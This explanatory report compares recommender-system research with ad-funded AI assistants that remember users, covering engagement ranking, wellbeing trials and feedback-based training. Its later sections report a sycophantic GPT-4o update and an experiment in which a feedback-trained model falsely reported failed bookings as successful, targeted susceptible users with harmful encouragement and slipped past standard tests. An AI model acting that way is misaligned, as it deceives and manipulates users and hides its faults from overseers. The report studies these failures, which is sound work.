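# What research on recommender systems predicts for ad-funded AI assistants that remember their users

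## What is an ad-funded assistant with memory, and how does it resemble a recommender system?

An ad-funded assistant is an AI assistant that is free or cheap to use because advertisers cover some or all of the cost. OpenAI's ChatGPT has been one since February 2026. An assistant has persistent memory if it stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. For example, a user who mentions a nut allergy in March gets suitable recipes in June without mentioning it again.

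A recommender system is software that ranks items from a large collection for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react to them. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook, the videos on YouTube and the films on Netflix. Many of these services are funded by advertising, and for well over a decade researchers have studied what happens when companies tune recommenders to increase clicks, viewing time and return visits. Their findings apply to assistants to the extent that assistants resemble recommenders, and the resemblance is closer in some parts than in others.

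### How a recommender works

A recommender picks a few items from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The system starts with information about the user and the context, such as the time of day or the video now playing. A fast, rough filter then narrows the collection from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system keeps those with the highest scores. Many systems then compare the remaining items with one another and reorder them, for instance to prevent a single topic or source from filling the page.

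The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a current example of a recommender system. X released the feed's code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to X's documentation (2026), the feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere that a machine-learning system retrieves. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, ranks all of these posts together. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model, so recommender systems and chatbots already share some technology.

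The score itself is usually simple arithmetic. For each candidate the model estimates the probability of several reactions, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Twitter's code from 2023 shows how such a formula works. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. If a retweet counts as one point, a hypothetical post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.1% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. A second post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28. The second post ranks far higher, although the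 user is five times less likely to like it, because the company decided to give replies much more weight than likes. Platforms revise such decisions often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which also notes that the formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a press on "not interested in this tweet".

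People in the industry call this kind of ranking "optimising for engagement", where engagement means measured user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. According to Stray and colleagues, companies choose these behaviours because they are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. Scores often include other factors, such as the credibility of a news source or the variety of a playlist.

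When a user clicks on a recommendation, skips a song or watches a video to the end, that action is added to the user's history and to the data the system uses for later predictions. Companies also ask users directly. Stray and colleagues mention that Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and that YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. But only a tiny fraction of users ever see a survey question, and behavioural data outnumber the answers by many orders of magnitude. Recommenders therefore rely on the assumption that behaviour is a reasonable proxy for what people want, which *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes as useful for personalisation but imperfect.

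### How an assistant answers, remembers and shows an advertisement

An assistant writes its answers rather than ranking finished ones. It does this with a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on everything in the model's input. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists the main signals at this second stage: ratings of conversations, pairwise comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, and other measures of immediate satisfaction. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the assistant to favour answers that the second model scores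 highly.

The resulting model is generally the same for every user and doesn't change until the developer releases another version. Personal information reaches it through the input. When a user sends a message, the assistant's software assembles a text that includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, saved facts about the user and, in some products, extracts or summaries of past chats. The model uses all of this to produce its answer. An assistant therefore typically becomes better informed about a user through changes to its saved notes rather than to the model.

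Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which finds patterns across users, so a new user who has watched two films gets suggestions based on what thousands of similar viewers watched next. An assistant's memory instead holds mostly what one person has written about their plans, worries and circumstances. It may contain far fewer data points than a viewing history, but a single line such as "I've just been made redundant" can reveal more about that person than months of clicks.

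A further step selects the ad. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches submitted ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. An illustration of the settings also lists memory as a factor, and users can turn this personalisation off. The ads compete on bids in an auction weighted by relevance. The winning ad appears apart from the answer and is labelled as sponsored. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers (answer independence), and that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats.

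Described this way, the ad selector is a recommender. It has a collection of existing items, a user history, a relevance score and user reactions to learn from, and Stray and colleagues list ad targeting among the ordinary uses of recommenders. Findings about recommenders should therefore apply to it with little change. The assistant's text generator resembles a recommender more loosely, so each finding needs a separate argument before it can be applied there.

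| | Recommender system | The assistant's answer | The ad beside the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is chosen** | Existing items: posts, videos, products | Newly written text | Existing ads from advertisers |
| **Signal learned from** | Mostly behaviour: clicks, viewing time, replies | Ratings and comparisons of answers | Clicks, dismissals, purchases |
| **Known of the user** | Past behaviour, profile, similar users | Current chat, saved memories, past chats | Current chat and ad history; past chats and memory where enabled |
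| **Who pays** | Often advertisers; on some services, subscribers | Subscribers, business customers and advertisers | Advertisers, mostly per click or outcome |
| **How often updated** | User history at once; the model often within days | Memory between chats; the model every few weeks or months | As results from ads come in |

The top row shows the biggest difference. A recommender can only recommend what already exists, whereas an assistant can write something new, tailored to a single reader. This much wider range of possible outputs gives the assistant, at least in principle, more ways to please or persuade.

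A second difference, which the table leaves out, is that assistants usually act on a request. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* counts personal assistant software, along with search engines and shopping sites, as a less central example of a recommender for this reason: the user has to state an intention. Unlike the first difference, this one gives users some protection, because they can check the result against what they asked for. Someone who asked for a train time knows whether they got one, while someone scrolling through a feed asked for nothing in particular. The protection is weaker in the open-ended conversations that memory encourages, because a person may start one with no clearer a request than they would bring to a feed.

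The difference in the updating row affects how quickly any harm or benefit appears. A recommender that finds something users cannot resist can exploit it almost immediately. A language model acquires its general habits in training, so a habit that pleases raters reaches all users with the next release and stays until a later release removes it. Memory updates quickly, but it changes the information the model receives, not its training objective.

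### The business in late 2026

OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans carry no ads. During the test, OpenAI withheld ads from users it knew or predicted to be under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The first advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* (2026).

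ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly, reaching an annualised revenue of $100 million within six weeks and $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) counted tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion weekly users. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* raised the totals to 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers since launch and 1.2 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the annualised figure at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November. Annualised figures extrapolate a short period of sales to a full year, and sales around Cyber Monday are highly unrepresentative. Even $3 billion would be less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion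 of revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026. Subscriptions and business customers still pay for most of ChatGPT, so for now it depends on advertisers much less than a typical social network does.

The way advertisers pay has also changed, which may matter more than the totals for a comparison with recommenders. At launch they paid for views. By the end of August most campaigns paid per click or used bidding optimised for outcomes, and OpenAI described two tools, a pixel and a "Conversions API", as important foundations for measuring those outcomes. Such tools typically report what people do on an advertiser's own site after seeing or clicking an ad. An ads system that earns by the click or the sale has to predict what a particular person will do, just as a recommender does, whereas one that earns by the view only has to fill a space. OpenAI says its system always uses the current conversation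 and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also use the person's "broader ChatGPT experience".

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the main providers had officially documented as of May 2026:

- Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below its answers. The whole conversation within a session can trigger them, but the documented trigger does not extend to earlier sessions.
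- Google places ads above, below and in some markets inside AI Overviews, the summaries it writes at the top of search results. It selects them with the ranking systems and signals of its existing ad auctions. For the separate Gemini app, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads.
- Meta discloses no paid placement inside Meta AI chats. It does state that it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise both content and ads across its platforms.
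- Perplexity, an AI search service, sells products through its answers but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among them.
- Anthropic has committed to keeping its assistant Claude free of ads, on grounds that bear on whether assistance and advertising belong together at all.

ChatGPT is the most complete example of an ad-funded assistant with memory, since it puts ads next to its answers and can use remembered information to choose them. With Meta's assistant, the ad need not appear in the chat. What a person tells the assistant can affect what an ordinary recommender later shows them on Instagram or Facebook, so they would not find this commercial influence by examining the assistant's answers.

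### Where recommender alignment research came from

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend when nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. Vendrov and Nixon made an early case for treating recommenders as an alignment problem. They were writing for effective altruists, a movement that tries to compare causes by how much good an extra person or dollar would do. They objected that the largest recommenders are optimized for easily measured quantities, such as clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. An aligned recommender would serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think, and would do so without constant supervision.

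Part of their argument was that billions of people already used recommenders, so researchers could test ideas on these systems and quickly learn what failed before anyone had to align more powerful AI. The other part was about scale. They estimated that people used such services for about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and guessed that better alignment would improve that time by 1%, a gain equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov warned of "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and according to a note added in 2021, the evidence tying concrete harms directly to recommenders was weak. Readers have often assumed those harms were better established than they were, though the case for the field did not rest on them.

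One of the essay's suggestions looks much like an assistant with memory. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a conversational recommender that would let people describe long-term goals in their own words, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and would adjust its suggestions to make those goals easier to reach. They also saw the risk that a system able to serve someone's long-term goals could become deeply involved in that person's life, and that a company could use the same ability to build a more addictive product.

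A survey by Stray and colleagues, published in June 2024, brought the subject closer to engineering. Its 22 authors came from universities and non-profit groups as well as from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They combined earlier lists of values with the results of a workshop for about 40 people, nearly all based in the United States, to list about thirty values a recommender might serve, including privacy, mental health, entertainment and civic engagement. They then described how a company could build one of these values into a product by defining a metric for it, adding the metric to the ranking, testing the change on a small group of users, and limiting how far later changes may erode the gain.

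When the test shows that the value has improved but engagement has fallen, Stray and colleagues report that teams inside the company negotiate over whether the improvement justifies the loss. Their survey offers no procedure for deciding which values should take priority, and lists the question among the field's major open problems.

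## Are people better off with the content they engage with most?

Teams face that trade-off only because what people respond to can differ from what makes them better off, or from what they endorse on reflection. This difference is the engagement-wellbeing gap. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model in which people's choices don't reliably show what they want, even to a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. Economists call the inference from choices to wants "revealed preference". A company relying on it might expect the gap to be small, because users are free to close the app, so if they stay longer after a change to the feed, they presumably like the change.

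### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. An impulsive self reacts first, and if the current item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, based on how the visit is likely to go. The model treats the reflective self's valuation as the user's own. Four quantities determine what happens:

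- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it remains interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

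While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the company changes the feed in a way that raises only p, for instance by favouring videos that end on a cliffhanger.

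| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 increases time spent by 40% and cuts the value of the visit by 80%. The company sees only rising engagement until p = 5/6, where the value reaches zero. Beyond that point, the user stops visiting.

Better content could have produced the same rise. If q had risen from 0.9 to about 0.93 while p stayed at zero, visits would also have lengthened from 10 items to 14, but their value would have risen from 5 to 7. A company that records only visit length cannot tell these two cases apart.

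Moreish content is not always harmful, because it may also be more worthwhile. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at p ≈ 0.9, where visits last almost 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only up to the peak, and engagement figures don't show where the peak is.

The model shows how a gap can arise without greed or advertising, but it can't show how large real gaps are. It also assumes that people have the inner conflict it describes.

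### Using more than one intends

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 test of that assumption. The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody required or paid them to set limits, yet 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who already used their phones as they intended would have no reason to pay for limits.

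The economists also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The economists fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems, compounded by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

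The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user foresees how a visit will go and stays away when it isn't worth it. But real users who underestimate how long they will stay may keep returning to a service that leaves them worse off, so a company cannot rely on users leaving as a sign of harm.

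The 31% covers everything that draws people to these apps, including messages from friends, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recommenders. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. A service that people overuse can still benefit them on balance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the loss from overuse at roughly $20 billion a year across the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

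### What an engagement-ranked feed selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

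Participants preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is a very small difference. For political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological one. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or their own side, by 0.24. Readers reported feeling more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

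The effect on use was much larger. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to figures collected in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The two results come from different groups of users and use different units, so they don't give a precise ratio. But they show that the algorithm greatly increased consumption while barely increasing how much people wanted what they saw.

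Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets according to that person's answers, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side had dropped out. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, so a platform with more tweets might get a better result.

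### What happens when people leave

If these services made their users much worse off, people who quit should feel noticeably better. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of wellbeing.

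Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook for all six weeks and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

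If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review that the researchers cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

These trials removed a whole service, including contact with friends, so they don't isolate the effect of its recommender. In the 2020 trial, people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The trial therefore largely compared one app with others, many of which probably rank by engagement too. The trials also can't show what would happen if everyone left together. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite research in which social media appears to benefit its users until the harm to non-users, who risk being left out, is counted.

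A more direct test is to change the ranking and leave the rest of the service alone. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, add or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives in a six-month experiment. Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and participants who saw them reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of these rankings were chosen to reduce political hostility, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so a ranking designed for wellbeing might do better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any move away from engagement ranking makes people happier.

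Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A company's existing ranking may not maximize engagement, so some changes could serve users at no cost to the business.

### When surveys and quality signals pay off

Companies have a commercial reason to look for such changes, because they want users to keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence on retention at a workshop for 18 people from industry and research, with seven major platforms represented. Ranking by predicted engagement clearly beats showing the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. But the workshop participants generally believed that other signals could raise retention further.

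One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or as an authoritative source. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed several quality scores from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

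In both cases the benefit took months to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would probably have favoured rejecting YouTube's change and dropping Facebook's quality terms. Quality signals can therefore benefit a company overall, but the company has to measure for long enough to find out.

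Platforms can also survey users about individual posts or videos, and five of the seven platforms already did. Because answers are scarce, companies train a model to predict what each user would say. Partnership on AI explains in *Beyond Engagement* that the predicted answer can then be included in the ranking score alongside predicted likes and replies. The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. People also tire of surveys, those who respond differ from those who don't, and small changes in wording alter the results. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

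Retention reflects a more considered choice than a click does, but it is still a measure of behaviour, and increasing it doesn't necessarily improve anyone's life. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new ranking for "meaningful social interaction" with a group that had gone without the changes for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

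A recommender can also turn a well-meant change into another source of engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The paper's explanation is that the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated, so it kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. In one sense the system had learned to serve these users' tastes better, but it had no way to take into account that the campaign was meant to get them to sleep.

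### The objection that nobody can measure the gap

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender has questioned whether there is a problem to solve. People would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so in a basic sense these systems already serve them. The engineer saw no obvious way to measure any further benefit, and so no way to tell whether anyone was making progress. If a service followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether to trust the preferences or the cancellations. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so its interests should match its customers' as long as they spend their money on what they want.

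Research on Netflix supports the claim that recommendations are useful. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), co-written by Netflix employees, estimates that engagement would fall by 12% if the service ranked titles by popularity, and by 4% if it used an older personalisation technique. Most of the extra viewing comes from matching people with suitable titles rather than from just showing them titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which an improved recommender increased overall engagement, and attributes this to better-matched titles of middling popularity replacing some of the biggest hits.

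These findings fit the benign case in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where visits lengthen because the content is better. But the outcome measured is engagement, which also rises in the harmful case, so the figures alone can't rule out harm. Random selection is also a very low standard. Users might well prefer recommended content to a random selection and still wish the platform would stop offering them more of it.

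Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest a more demanding test. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more. Researchers can measure this, for instance by letting people set tomorrow's limits today, as the 2020 experiment did. The engineer's argument about subscriptions has some force here too, since people think more carefully about renewing than about letting the next episode play, but users of a free service never have to decide whether to renew.

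The objection is harder to answer when reasonable measures disagree. In the 2018 Facebook trial, about 80% of those who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Yet the median user had asked for $100 to stay away for four weeks, and deactivating reduced the amount people asked for to stay away another four weeks by at most 14%. Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure should take priority. A company that wanted to close the gap would have to choose for itself, and its choice could change the rankings.

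### How large an effect to expect

This evidence predicts that in any system tuned to user reactions, some gains in engagement will bring users little or no benefit, and the engagement data will not show which ones. The problem should be worst where the system learns from quick, effortless reactions. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking an item or writing a longer comment, tend to be more valuable for retention than a like or a brief reply. The problem should also be worse for some subjects than others, as the ratings of political tweets suggest. Assistant developers learn partly from people's explicit ratings, which are more deliberate than clicks, so the gap between engagement and benefit could be smaller for assistants or take another form.

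The average effect on broad measures of wellbeing is likely to be small, below 0.1 standard deviations for giving up an entire service for some weeks and below 0.05 for a change in ranking. Effects can be much larger on narrower measures, such as the 31% of use that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute to self-control problems. A small average effect could also include serious harm to a minority. If an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations fell entirely on one user in ten, each of them would lose 0.5, nearly twice the effect of the average psychological intervention. No study described here has found harm this concentrated, but overuse varies widely between users, so the harm is unlikely to be evenly distributed.

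Small studies can easily miss effects of this size. By the standard formula, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 12,500 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If a company tests a new feature on a few hundred users and finds no change in their wellbeing, it has learned very little about whether the feature harms them.

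## Does training an assistant on users' reactions produce the same gap?

Like a recommender company, an assistant's developer collects users' reactions. These reactions matter mostly when the developer trains a new version of the model and when it decides whether to release that version.

### How a thumbs-up reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training. Engineers first train a model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each new answer. These signals include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a feed.

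Staff then test the new version on standard sets of questions, check its safety and spend time talking to it. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest keep the old one. It compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

The side-by-side choices are also used in training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, Wall Street Journal) reports that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the resulting method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to text reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

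An approving reaction is more deliberate than time spent, so in the two-selves model it probably comes more from the reflective self. But users usually rate an answer before acting on it, and they can judge only what they can see.

| Signal | What the user does | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Chooses to rate an answer | Errors and harm that the user discovers later, or never |
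| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two answers before acting on either | The same, plus any fault that both answers share |
| Return visit | Opens the assistant again another day | Whether usefulness or habit brought the user back |
| Time spent | Stays in the conversation | Whether the conversation was rewarding or just slow to produce an answer |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged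 them towards impulsive actions.

Almost every measurement had supported the release. The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said these users were also more likely to come back each day. The return rate therefore didn't reveal any problem that the ratings had missed.

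Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The company trusted users' positive reactions more than its staff's concerns and launched the model.

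Complaints started immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. One possible reason the complaints contrasted with the A/B test is that praise can be pleasant in one answer and irritating once a user notices that every idea gets it. The people who complained publicly may also have differed from the average user.

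In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second account, it also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. But OpenAI withdrew only the worst version. The version it restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

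This is the clearest case of the gap in a widely used assistant, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes a test of the same update without the new reward. The case does show that the problem can arise without advertising, since ChatGPT carried no ads until ten months later.

### Usage targets at OpenAI

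OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT since early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that it watches whether users return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The return rate is a more defensible target than time spent, but the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw did well on it.

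In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users, and some of them complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

Schechner and colleagues reported that in December Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Training on such signals had previously produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase in daily users. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to stop feedback from having too much influence. The pressure to grow continued. In July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly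 users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach seven months earlier.

These reports show that the company had a strong incentive to train on users' reactions, but not how much weight those reactions carry in the models that ChatGPT uses in late 2026.

### What happens when nothing else holds the model back

A company's update mixes many changes, so researchers have studied the effect of training on feedback separately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. Their method learns from single answers marked good or bad, the form in which companies receive such ratings.

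The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some talked to a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, some wanted to book a trip, some asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and some asked political questions. At first the researchers assumed all users would reward bad answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When the booking tool failed, for instance, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

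The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

This happens because the model is rewarded for its average rating. A model that treats everyone alike has to choose between pleasing the 2% and the 98%. If it can tell them apart, it can please both and raise that average. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

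Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

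Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some users react this way, but not how many real users do. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant has.

### Do real users reward bad answers?

Many assistants side with users in their quarrels with other people, even when the user seems to be at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

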